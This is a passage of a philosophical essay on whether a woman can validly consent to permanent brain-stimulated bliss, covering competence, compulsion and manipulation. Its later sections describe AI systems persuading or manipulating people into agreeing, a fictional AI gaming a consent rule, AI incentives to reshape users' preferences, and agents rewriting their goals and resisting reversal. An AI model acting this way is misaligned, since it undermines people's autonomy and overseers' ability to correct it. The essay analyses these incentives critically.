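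Some writers would also require a decision to be authentic, meaning that it expresses the patient's real values and not those of an illness. Beeker and colleagues are wary of this test because doctors can apply it only once they know what the patient has decided, so they will be tempted to call a choice inauthentic because it is unusual. People also change their minds about life for good reasons when they fall ill. Both points help Ada, whose wish is very unusual.

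Yet Beeker and colleagues reject one patient's consent because of what she wanted. Doctors offered a 49-year-old woman electroconvulsive therapy for depression and told her that about 1 patient in 3,000 dies of complications. She replied that she hoped to be the one. Beeker and colleagues argue that consent exists to protect patients from harm, so someone who uses it to seek harm isn't acting autonomously.

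This result seems right, but the reason for it seems doubtful. Her doctors shouldn't have taken her answer as agreement to be treated, because she wasn't interested in the treatment. But she understood the risk. To call her incompetent because she wanted to die is to judge her by the content of her decision, which Beeker and colleagues themselves warn against. Their principle also wouldn't clearly exclude Ada. She wants bliss because she thinks it would be good for her, and anyone who says she is asking to be harmed has already assumed that she is wrong.

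A Dutch case comes closer to hers. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received his electrodes, the stimulation made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make decisions, and a mood stabilizer didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgment came back, but his movement became so poor that he was bedridden. No setting gave him both, so he could live in a nursing home with a clear mind or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about.

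His doctors carried out a thorough ethical evaluation and judged him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they let him decide in that condition. He chose the stimulation, and they had him committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

A competent man chose to become incompetent, and his doctors acted on his choice. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, compares this to an advance directive, in which people decide beforehand how doctors should treat them if dementia takes away their capacity to decide. But here the decision itself would immediately take away the man's capacity. Glannon finds it paradoxical that an autonomous decision would do this, but he doesn't conclude that the decision was invalid. The man showed no obvious disturbance of mood when he made it, and Glannon argues that even mild depression or desperation would not have made him incompetent.

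Glannon thinks the doctors also had a duty to offer to switch the stimulator off later, so that the man could reconsider with a clear head. But if he competently refused that offer too, they would have to respect his refusal. This view largely supports Ada's case. If a competent patient may give up both his capacity to decide and any later chance to regain it, it is hard to see why a decision to stop choosing would be incompetent in itself.

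The man was choosing the lesser of two evils, though. He put up with mania as a side effect so that he could move, whereas Ada has a good life and wants the state itself. That difference could matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to help, but it has little bearing on competence, since a person can understand her aim as well as she understands a side effect. The man was better informed than Ada because he had been manic before and knew what had come of it.

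Other people in his position would have chosen differently. Glannon mentions Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years and took nothing stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he would rather be in torment than unable to think clearly. Nobody takes this as a sign that Freud was incompetent. If people may value clear thought so highly, we need a reason why valuing it less should count against their competence.

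Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, complains that philosophers read too much into cases like this. Felicitas Kraemer thinks the patient's decision had more to do with authenticity than with autonomy, while Glannon discusses it as a matter of autonomy. Richter objects that Kraemer's conclusions rest on what one patient said. The warning is fair. In the Dutch case, one medical team accepted such a choice after careful thought, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the choice was valid.

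### Wanting more without enjoying it

Ada's clinic should not rely on people continuing to ask for its procedure as proof that it produces bliss. The best reason is the case of a 48-year-old woman in the United States, described in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986). To relieve her chronic pain, surgeons had placed an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and she could work the stimulator herself. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she kept the current at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength.

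Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report's account of what happened next. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and stopped washing. She tampered with the device to get more current, and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She carried on through several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over the last two years she also had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged people to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. According to Nautilus, her family finally pressed her to get help. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

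Berridge distinguishes between wanting a reward and liking it. The two depend on partly different brain processes, so an electric current could strengthen the wanting while leaving the liking unchanged or even weakening it.

The woman enjoyed the stimulation at first, but it is much less certain that she still enjoyed it two years later. Her demands for the device are evidence that she wanted it, but she would have made them whether or not she still liked it. To find out whether people like the stimulation, the clinic would have to ask them how they feel while the current is on, as Synofzik did. At 5 volts, his patient called the feeling fantastic but also rated his anxiety at 7. Counting how often he pressed a button would not have revealed the anxiety.

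Even these reports have weaknesses. Portenoy and colleagues found that the woman's verbal abilities got worse during stimulation, so the current impaired an ability she needed to describe the experience. Facial expressions are also unreliable, because a smile on half a face may be partly a direct effect of the current on the systems that control movement, which would make it rather like the lever pressing.

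Whether Ada's consent is valid depends more on information than on competence, because a clinic that can't distinguish pleasure from craving can't tell her what she is agreeing to. The clinic would first have to test which of the two its procedure causes, using people who could still withdraw, because Ada could neither complain nor withdraw afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how common such craving is among people with electrodes. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation as a treatment for depression, told Frank that stimulating the reward system will produce patients who demand more and more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, a co-author of Beeker's who has received part of his research funding from a maker of stimulators, answers that he has never seen even hypomania in the patients he stimulates in one part of that system. When the current is too high, he says, they feel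 as if they had drunk too much coffee.

The woman in pain, the man with Parkinson's disease and the man who wanted to be a little happier can't settle this. Doctors wrote about them because they were unusual, so their cases don't show how often such things happen. Beeker and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of patients stimulated in the same area as the Dutch man become hypomanic. The stimulation isn't always the cause of such problems, though. They describe a Parkinson's patient who took up gambling after his operation, lost his house and attempted suicide three times. The gambling stopped when his doctors changed his medication, although the stimulation continued. The woman and two men were also ill to begin with, their electrodes were in different places, and none of them was ever in anything like permanent bliss. Their cases do show that brain stimulation can create a compulsion,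 and that a responsible doctor might let a patient choose to become incompetent.

### Whether she is free to refuse

Even if nobody pressured Ada to accept the bliss, her decision could still fail to be voluntary if something in her own mind compelled it. Beeker and colleagues use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of this. People have desires to do things, and also desires about which of those desires should move them. A person acts autonomously when she acts on a desire that she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt's standard example of someone who lacks this autonomy is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug because he craves it but wishes the craving didn't move him. The woman with the stimulator seems to have been in this position whenever she begged someone to take it away.

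Ada wants bliss, has thought about it for a long time, and is content to be a person who wants it. Once she is in bliss she may have no views about her own desires, but that doesn't affect a decision she made while she still had them. If the clinic has told her everything it knows and has good evidence that the pleasure is real, she meets all three conditions, and refusing her would override a valid choice.

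Frankfurt's account adds to the case against relying on a trial. Before Ada has had any stimulation, she can't be craving it, so the stimulation can't have caused her request. After a weekend in bliss, she might be willing, or she might be an addict who has not yet become unwilling, and she might not find out which for a long time. The clinic can therefore be most confident that she is asking freely before the trial, when she knows least about how bliss feels.

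## How the offerer can shape the choice

Even if stimulation didn't prompt Ada's request, other people might have. The *offerer* is whoever makes permanent bliss available and presents it to her, which might be a clinic, a firm, a state or an AI system. So far the offerer has only answered her questions. A real one would probably gain something if Ada agreed, and it could do a lot to get her agreement before she signed anything.

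### From the menu to the mind

The shallowest way to influence Ada is to control which options she sees, and when. Suppose the clinic can also provide bliss for a single year, but leaves this out of its brochure. Ada may then choose permanent bliss when she would have preferred the year. The clinic could also time its offer for the week after her father's funeral. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, gives the example of someone who knows that their partner gives way more easily after a good meal, and so waits until after dinner to bring up the vacation they want. An AI system that advised Ada could narrow the options she considers without hiding any. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes how a system that recommends actions can lead people to stop considering the alternatives, until they nearly always choose the same thing.

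The offerer can also keep Ada's options the same and choose how to describe them. Answers to surveys about the experience machine vary with the wording, and a firm could test fifty descriptions of bliss on people like Ada, then send her the one that persuaded the most people.

A third method is to make the alternatives worse. Suppose Ada's greatest pleasure is singing in a choir. The firm buys the hall where the choir meets, closes it, and gives several of the other singers free places in bliss. Ada's evenings are now empty, though the firm has neither lied to her about bliss nor improved it. If she used to rate her life at 6 and bliss at 2, she would be right by her own standards to accept once the firm had brought her life below 2.

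The offerer could instead make Ada dependent by giving her a free hour of stimulation every evening for three months and then stopping. She might then sign up permanently just to end a craving like that of the woman with the electrode in her thalamus, even though she thinks no better of bliss than before.

Finally, the offerer can change what she wants. It might talk to her until she believes that singing was vanity and that rest is what matters, or it might alter her brain directly. She would then feel no pressure, because she would want what it offers and approve of wanting it.

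Deeper methods aren't always worse. A friend who gives Ada a good argument for bliss changes what she wants, and few people would object. Leaving the one-year option out of the brochure changes nothing about her, but it is dishonest. However, the influence of deeper methods is harder for Ada to discover and undo. She can learn about the missing option from another clinic, but once her wants have changed, she has no reason to look for other options.

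### What a conversation can do

Nobody has tested whether an AI system could persuade people to choose permanent bliss. The nearest evidence is about persuasion in politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Half of the persuasive conversations in the first experiment took 14 minutes or less. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had only chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

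| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, and the best of them could win £1,000. Their coaching consisted of about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

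The AI systems' advantage seems to come from giving more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also hardly notice falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with their sense that their partner had made things up (*r* = 0.05).

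This is a problem for a clinic that wants to inform Ada before she consents. An AI adviser could tell her far more than a doctor has time to, but with more errors, and she might feel equally well informed whether or not what it told her was true.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. So the effect extended to what people did with their money, as well as what they said they believed.

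Most of the effect faded, however. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Moving someone 13 points on a policy is a much smaller effect than getting her to give up forty years of decisions. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But Ada's offerer could talk to her every day for years. The fading of a persuasive effect also matters less when the choice is final, because a firm selling permanent bliss needs Ada to want it only on the day she signs.

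### Is the wish still hers?

Suppose Ada's history had been different. At 38 she liked her life and had no interest in bliss. A firm that sells it picked her as a likely customer, and its AI companion began talking to her in the evenings. The companion never told her anything false. It kept returning to the days that had gone badly, let the subject of singing drop, and had a good answer to every doubt she raised. The firm also bought the choir's hall and closed it. At 40 Ada asks for bliss and is glad that she wants it. If she had seen the firm's plan at 38, she would have deleted the companion. When a friend shows her the plan now, she says the firm did her a favor.

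This Ada meets Frankfurt's standard, since she wants to be moved by her desire for bliss. Frankfurt accepted such results because he thought it doesn't matter how a person comes to identify with a desire. But if the firm had made Ada desire bliss and hate the desire, she would have failed his test. She passes because the firm also made her welcome the desire, and it would be strange if interfering more with her mind made the desire more her own.

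Other philosophers therefore look at a desire's history. According to Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), John Christman and Alfred Mele hold that a person is autonomous only if her past was free of certain kinds of manipulation, so her present state of mind alone doesn't settle whether she is autonomous.

On Christman's version, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired at the time. Ada fails this test, because at 38 she would have deleted the companion. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman changed the test to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she came to have it. Ada seems to pass this one, unless the companion has also damaged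 her ability to reflect.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele discusses values that a person cannot shed and that she acquired in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind. In his best-known example, a dean wants an easygoing philosopher to work as hard as her most driven colleague, so he hires brainwashers to give her the colleague's values overnight. The two women then have the same values, but Mele thinks only the colleague is autonomous with respect to them.

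The companion influenced Ada largely through her own judgment, since she heard its arguments and thought about them, and she could still change her mind before the procedure. Mele's conditions therefore probably don't disqualify her wish. They would if the firm had implanted an unshakable wish with an electric current while she slept. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange such a change themselves, so the original Ada could ask a doctor to make her permanently content without losing her autonomy on that account, at least if she asked freely.

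Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people whose preferences adapt to what is available, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one can have. Adaptation happens without the person noticing, and it tends to reverse if the missing option comes back. So somebody could test whether Ada's wish came from adaptation by reopening the hall. If she regained her interest in singing and dropped her request, her preferences had adapted. If she stayed away, adaptation to the closed hall would be a poor explanation.

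But Ada might love singing as much as ever and judge, correctly, that her life is poor without it. Her preferences would then not have adapted. The firm would have wronged her by taking away something she wanted and selling her the next best thing, but there would be nothing wrong with her wish.

Enoch's account depends on a distinction between two values. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's life, and *non-alienation* is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. If Enoch is on a diet and his son takes away his dessert, Enoch lives more in accordance with his commitments but doesn't have the final say.

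A nudge need not damage either value. It changes the circumstances of a choice in a way known to influence behavior, without coercing anyone. In Enoch's example, a man keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon, so a cafeteria owner puts the bacon below eye level. The man can still take it, and by leaving it he keeps to his commitments. But he keeps to them because of the owner, not because the decision was his, and Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke. For Enoch, full autonomy means living by one's commitments *because* one has the final say.

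The Ada whom the firm persuaded can still refuse, and bliss fits what she now cares about. But the firm's influence is the main explanation for her choice. Her choice is therefore less autonomous than it could be, and closing the hall reduced its autonomy further by removing an option. Enoch thinks autonomy comes in degrees, so he can say this without denying that she has made a choice.

The table uses Christman's 1991 test to compare this Ada with another. While the other Ada sleeps, a current gives her an unshakable wish for bliss, and she welcomes the wish when she wakes.

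| | The firm persuades her over two years | The firm implants the wish overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own | Her own |
| Christman | Not her own | Not her own |
| Mele | Probably her own | Not her own |
| Elster | Her own, unless reopening the hall would end it | No objection, since it isn't an adaptation to her options |
| Enoch | Partly her own | Hardly her own |

Frankfurt's test is the least suitable when the offerer is powerful, because such an offerer can produce whatever attitude the test requires. The other tests are harder to satisfy this way. But a person who respects choice still has to decide whether to act on Ada's request, and knowing that it is "partly her own" isn't enough. It would help if somebody who gains nothing from her answer discussed the offer with her, the hall reopened, and she thought again knowing the firm's plan. If she still wanted bliss after that,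 the firm's guilt would be a much stronger reason to punish the firm than to refuse her request.

### Every wish has outside causes

The firm could object that all wishes have causes. Ada loves singing because her mother took her to lessons at six, despite Ada's protests, and because she has a good ear. The Ada who asked for bliss without prompting may have got the idea from a novel or from ten tiring years at work. If an outside cause prevents a wish from being her own, she has no wishes of her own, and the firm has taken nothing from her.

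This reasoning goes too far, because it would make a signature that Ada gave while drunk as good as one she gave while sober, since both have outside causes. People who value choice can accept that wishes have causes, but they need a way to tell which causes undermine a choice, and the firm's objection does show that this is difficult. For example, Christman's 1991 test counts the singing lessons as manipulation if Ada really did resist them when she was six. His later test gives a better answer, because the adult Ada is grateful for the lessons. But she is also grateful to the firm, so the later test would accept the firm's influence too.

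Enoch accepts the objection's point that no arrangement is free of influence, since the bacon has to go somewhere and an enrollment form needs some default. But he answers that most causes of a choice don't belong in a good explanation of it. The fact that a man's parents met 55 years ago doesn't help explain why he left the bacon, but the owner's plan to keep him from it is highly relevant, because the owner's intention matters. If the bacon had ended up below eye level for no particular reason, its position would have had the same effect, but we usually wouldn't mention it when explaining his choice.

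This answer has a weakness, because what belongs in a good explanation depends on what people take for granted. Enoch himself suggests that an explanation may not need to mention a nudge where everyone assumes that nudging is common. If so, the firm's influence would seem to reduce Ada's autonomy less in a city where every firm did the same. That can't be right, since having more people trying to influence her would not make her any better off.

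A more reliable difference is whether the influence would have stopped if it had been bad for Ada by standards she already held. Her mother would presumably have given up on the lessons if Ada had gone on hating them for years, whereas the companion would have looked for another approach. This test doesn't depend on how common manipulation is, and it distinguishes the firm from the friend who argues for bliss because he thinks it would suit her. But it is more lenient than Enoch's view, because a kind nudger who watched for signs of harm would pass it, and Enoch thinks that even kind nudges do some harm to autonomy.

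### Why a consent rule rewards getting consent

An obvious safeguard is to let the offerer act only with the person's consent. *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, imagines a very capable offerer under this rule. Hanna, the head of a games studio, builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI works out how to move people's minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies. It must get their consent first, and it must not coerce them.

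According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a summary by fans, people consent by saying the right words, however little they understand. CelestAI is also allowed to arrange events that lead people to agree, because its program doesn't define this as coercion. It wins over David, who is lonely, by playing on his failures with women. Lars, who cares about money and status, finds that his fortune buys less and less as other people leave for the game. He gets drunk on a single virtual beer, apparently because CelestAI has put a large amount of alcohol into his blood, and then agrees to go.

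Lars has an unpleasant first month as a pony. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy it, but only if he had asked, and that he would have refused at the start. He complains that CelestAI should have arranged for him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and he realizes that it has done this.

Without the rule, CelestAI wouldn't need to influence people's wishes about the game, because it could take people without their agreement. The rule makes their agreement the only thing it still needs, so any permitted method of making them more likely to agree becomes useful. The same is true of an offerer that works for money. Suppose it earns $10,000 for each person in bliss, and a conversation raises the chance that someone agrees from 2% to 5%. The conversation is then worth an average of $300 to the offerer, and a chat with an AI system would cost far less.

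An offerer can also get a yes by asking repeatedly. A fan commentary on TV Tropes points out that CelestAI keeps asking however often people refuse, and that it accepts an agreement given in anger. Suppose an offerer asks Ada once a week until she says yes, and her yes then lasts for forty years. Each time, there is a 1% chance that she is tired or sad enough to agree. If the weeks are independent, the chance that she has agreed is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%, after one year and 93% after five.

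The consent rule still does some good. In the story, one man refuses until he dies, and CelestAI can't upload him. Hanna could also have done better by requiring people to be sober and informed, though each such requirement would rule out only the methods of getting consent that she thought of. It would help more if the offerer gained nothing when people agreed, since it would then have no reason to get them to agree.

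Iceman wrote in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that no existing AI looked anything like CelestAI, because systems such as AlphaGo and GPT did not pursue a goal the way CelestAI does. But the point about consent doesn't depend on advanced technology. Sales staff who earn a commission on every signature have the same reason to get people to sign.

### When the offerer can change its own score

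CelestAI also aims to satisfy people, and it can influence what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem formally. The standard model of AI decision-making uses one fixed reward function to score everything that happens, but in the paper's model the score depends on the state of mind of the person the AI serves.

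At time *t*, the world is in state *s*ₜ and the person is in state of mind *θ*ₜ. The AI takes an action *a*ₜ, which can change both. *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in state of mind *θ* would give to this step. Two states of mind can score the same step differently, so the designer has to choose which one counts. One possibility is to use the person's preferences at the time of each step, and another is to use her first preferences throughout:

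U(at the time) = Σₜ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

U(first) = Σₜ *R*_θ₀(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Suppose Ada has ten periods left. At first she rates a period of ordinary life at 6 and a period of bliss at 2. If the offerer persuades her, she rates them at 3 and 10. For simplicity, assume that the persuasion takes no time and that she enters bliss at once.

| | The offerer leaves her alone | The offerer persuades her |
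|---|---|---|
| By her preferences at the time | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| By her first preferences | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| By the preferences persuasion would give her | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

An AI judged by Ada's preferences at the time would persuade her. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone about the results, because she really would be satisfied. If the AI were judged by her original preferences instead, it would leave her alone.

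The first AI would persuade her even if this took a long time and made her miserable. If persuading her takes *m* of *n* periods, and she rates those periods at 0, it scores 10(*n* − *m*) instead of 6*n*. Persuading her raises its score if *n* is more than 2.5*m*. Over ten periods, the AI could spend three persuading her and still score 70 instead of 60. If each period were one of Ada's forty years, it could spend fifteen. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a lasting change in someone's preferences raises the average score an AI can get from then on, and the AI can plan far enough ahead, its best policy is to make the change.

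An offerer that needs only Ada's agreement would be worse for her. It could stop as soon as she preferred bliss, for example when she rated ordinary life at 3 and bliss at 4. She would then agree to ten periods of bliss that she rated at 40 in total, although she would have rated ten periods of her old life at 60. The AI judged by her satisfaction would at least have no reason to do this.

In a more ordinary example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob rates seeing a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. An AI scored by his current ratings at each step always shows him conspiracy theories if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to keep users engaged over a long period have much the same incentive. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, but it also encourages tricks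 that work immediately, such as misleading headlines.

Judging an AI by first preferences protects Ada from the firm, but it creates other problems. Suppose she first rates bliss at 10 and ordinary life at 3, then falls in love and comes to rate ordinary life at 12. The AI would still aim for bliss, and if it needed her consent, it would have a reason to talk her out of her new preference. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. First preferences can even favor changing a person. In an example they adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that served this ambition would make him one and keep him in that life even after he came to dislike it.

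They compare eight ways of scoring an AI and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious. The most cautious allows the AI to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as being left alone in every state of mind they could reach. This rules out persuading Ada, because the result scores 20 instead of 60 by her original preferences. But it could also rule out giving bliss to the original Ada, who asked for it without any encouragement. If the AI could have talked her into preferring her ordinary life, it would have to refuse her request because of a preference she never held.

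Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can look good in a different story. Suppose Ada is depressed. She rates a day in bed at 6 and a day with her choir at 2, and after some months with a therapist she rates them at 3 and 10. The totals in the table stay the same, but hardly anyone would want the therapist to leave her alone. The scores don't show that Ada asked for the therapy, that she knows what it is meant to do, or that the therapist will stop if she says so.

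## Whether the earlier or the later self has authority

A good therapist can point to former patients who are glad of their treatment, and a clinic that provides bliss could do something similar. Ada's *later self*, meaning Ada after the procedure has changed what she values, will approve of the decision she made at 40 if she has any opinion about it. But the procedure itself would produce that approval, so it may not be evidence that she chose well.

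### Approval that the change produces

Suppose the staff put Tom, who hates the idea of bliss, through the procedure while he is asleep. By morning he is as content as Ada and doesn't want to go back. If Ada's approval afterwards justified her procedure, Tom's would justify his. The same reasoning would excuse anyone who wronged a person and then changed the victim's feelings about it.

According to Pettigrew, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a test of this kind to nudges, holding that a nudge is compatible with autonomy if the person is happy with it, and with the resulting decision, after learning how it worked. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on someone firmly opposed to adopting a child. The person gives in, comes to love the child, and is glad of the pressure after learning of the government's methods. The nudge passes the test,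 though it hardly seems compatible with autonomy. Pettigrew asks whether there is a better test but doesn't offer one.

Still, people often rely, and often rightly, on how they expect to feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding to work on a paper instead of going to a movie because she would be glad of it the next day. She thinks this is good reasoning because working on the paper was already the better option before she chose it. That is why she will be glad, so her gladness is a sign of which option was better.

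In other cases, the choice creates the reason for being glad. If a 14-year-old has a baby, she will love the child and prefer that it exists, and Harman thinks this preference will be reasonable. But the girl doesn't love the child before she conceives it, so she doesn't yet have that reason. If she waits, she will probably be just as glad of a child she has in her twenties. Harman therefore rejects the principle that if people expect to have a reasonable preference later, when they will be at least as well placed to judge, they should have it now.

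Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely support her family. A fifth child would leave her and the other children considerably worse off, so she shouldn't have one. Yet if she did, she would be far more intensely glad of it than she would ever be of having decided against it. Similarly, Ada in bliss might be more delighted with her decision than she could be with any decision she made in ordinary life, but the procedure would have produced that intensity.

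Harman lists several things that make future gladness a poor guide, including misleading evidence and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The second seems likely in Ada's case. A simpler problem is that the procedure would make people approve of it whether or not it was good for them, which also makes a yes after a trial dose hard to interpret. Ada's reasons therefore have to be ones she already has at 40, but this doesn't count against her choice.

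### Whose judgment should count

The obvious alternative is to let the present self decide. Ada now wants bliss and Tom doesn't, so she goes in and he stays out. These are the answers a person who respects choice would want, but the rule is harder to defend as a theory of what people have reason to do. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but expects not to want it then. Nagel thought it would be irrational to act on the present desire.

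*A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that acting only on present desires can still be prudent, because many present desires are about the future. But Ada might not care now what happens to her at 70, and it would be odd to conclude that she therefore has no reason to avoid agony at that age. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people's future reasons already have authority over them. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks this is true only in some cases.

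Someone who respects choice can accept that Ada's future reasons count now, because Ada may be mistaken about what she has reason to do and still have the authority to decide. The objection is more serious for someone who also thinks her present preferences settle what would be good for her.

Letting the later self decide instead would permit what the staff did to Tom. It also often gives no answer, because the choice determines which later self there will be. Ada will approve of the procedure if she has it, but if she declines and sings in her choir for twenty more years, she may be glad at 60 that she declined, in which case either choice would be right once she had made it.

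Pettigrew prefers to count all of a person's selves. He suggests that a person making a decision should score each outcome by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would rate it, including only the future selves who would exist in that outcome.

Suppose Tom has been an adult for 20 years and has 40 years left, and that his self in each year rates lives from 0 to 10. In ordinary life, he rates ordinary life at 6 and bliss at 0, but in bliss he would rate bliss at 10. If every year has equal weight, bliss scores (20 × 0 + 40 × 10) / 60 = 6.7, and ordinary life scores 6. By this measure, Tom should go into bliss, although he has never wanted to. That advice is surprising, even though it doesn't entitle anyone to force him.

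Giving Tom's earlier selves more weight can change the answer. If they have a share *w* of the total weight, bliss scores 10 × (1 − *w*), so Tom should refuse when *w* is above 0.4. Pettigrew leaves open how much weight each self should have, and whether past selves should have any. Because the answer depends on these weights, Tom can't use the method to decide until someone has justified them.

The number of selves also depends on what Tom decides. Suppose each past year counts ten times as much as a future year. With 40 years left, bliss scores only 1.7, so he should stay out. If the equipment could keep him alive and blissful until he was 1,000, bliss would score 8.3, and he should go in. The satisfied selves of those 960 years would outweigh his earlier selves, but they would exist only because he accepted.

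Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this connection comes in degrees. A person may be so weakly connected to her distant future self that she should treat it somewhat as she would treat another person. He concluded that great imprudence can be morally wrong. For example, a boy who starts smoking may be wronging the man he will be at sixty, just as he would wrong anyone else by harming them in that way.

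If Ada in bliss is almost another person, Ada's consent at 40 may not cover that person. But it is hard to say how that person is harmed, since she is enjoying herself and wants nothing else. Ada's decision would be rather like ending her own life and leaving her body to a happy stranger who can't make decisions. An objection that the stranger has a claim to be able to decide would rest on a view about what kind of life is good for her, since she has made no choice for anyone to override.

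Parfit's view also affects ordinary commitments, such as a mortgage that a woman takes out at 30 and will still be repaying at 55, or a couple's promises for the rest of their lives. Parfit was prepared to say that commitments can weaken as psychological connections do. Someone who finds this hard to accept for mortgages needs a reason to apply it to Ada. The reason can't simply be that Ada will have changed a great deal, because some people change a great deal between 30 and 55.

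### Agents that can rewrite their goals

An AI scored by a person's preferences at the time can gain by changing them, as Carroll and colleagues found. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study a similar incentive in agents that can change their own goals. An agent's goal at time *t* is a function *u*ₜ that gives each step of what happens a score from 0 to 1. The agent tries to maximize the expected total over all future steps *k*, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less:

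Hedonistic agent: Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(what has happened up to step *k*)

Realistic agent: Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(what has happened up to step *k*)

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the goal it will have then, while the realistic agent scores every step by its present goal. "Hedonistic" here means only that the agent wants to meet whatever goal it will have at the time. It needn't feel or want pleasure.

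No agent can score more than 1 at any step, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 if γ is 0.95. The hedonistic agent can get this by adopting a goal that scores everything at 1. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to rewrite its goal this way. It then has no reason to play well, but it does have a reason to stop anyone from changing the goal back.

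The realistic agent would leave the goal alone, even if it found the bug. It judges any change by its present goal, winning at chess, and can predict that the rewritten program would play worse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its first goal, every policy it later gives itself will also choose the best actions by that goal. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

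They also describe an *ignorant* agent, which judges by its present goal but doesn't realize that a modified version of itself will act differently. It is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may seriously damage itself by accident. Ada would make the same mistake if she accepted the procedure thinking that she could always decide to leave if it disappointed her.

The result counts against accepting bliss *because* one will approve of it later, which is the hedonistic agent's reason for rewriting its goal. It doesn't count against bliss as such. A realistic Tom refuses the procedure, but a realistic Ada accepts it if her present goal is pleasure, because by that goal she loses little in giving up her ability to decide.

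Some of the assumptions fit people badly. The agent can make any change to itself at any time. This mismatch matters least, since an agent with fewer opportunities to change has fewer ways to go wrong. The agent also knows what each change will do, while Ada can't know much about forty years of bliss. And its goals can't be about its own modifications, so it cares about changing its goal only if the change affects what happens afterwards. People often care directly about what sort of person they will become. Ada's brother may not want to stop caring about his children, even if a drug guaranteed that he would treat them just as well.

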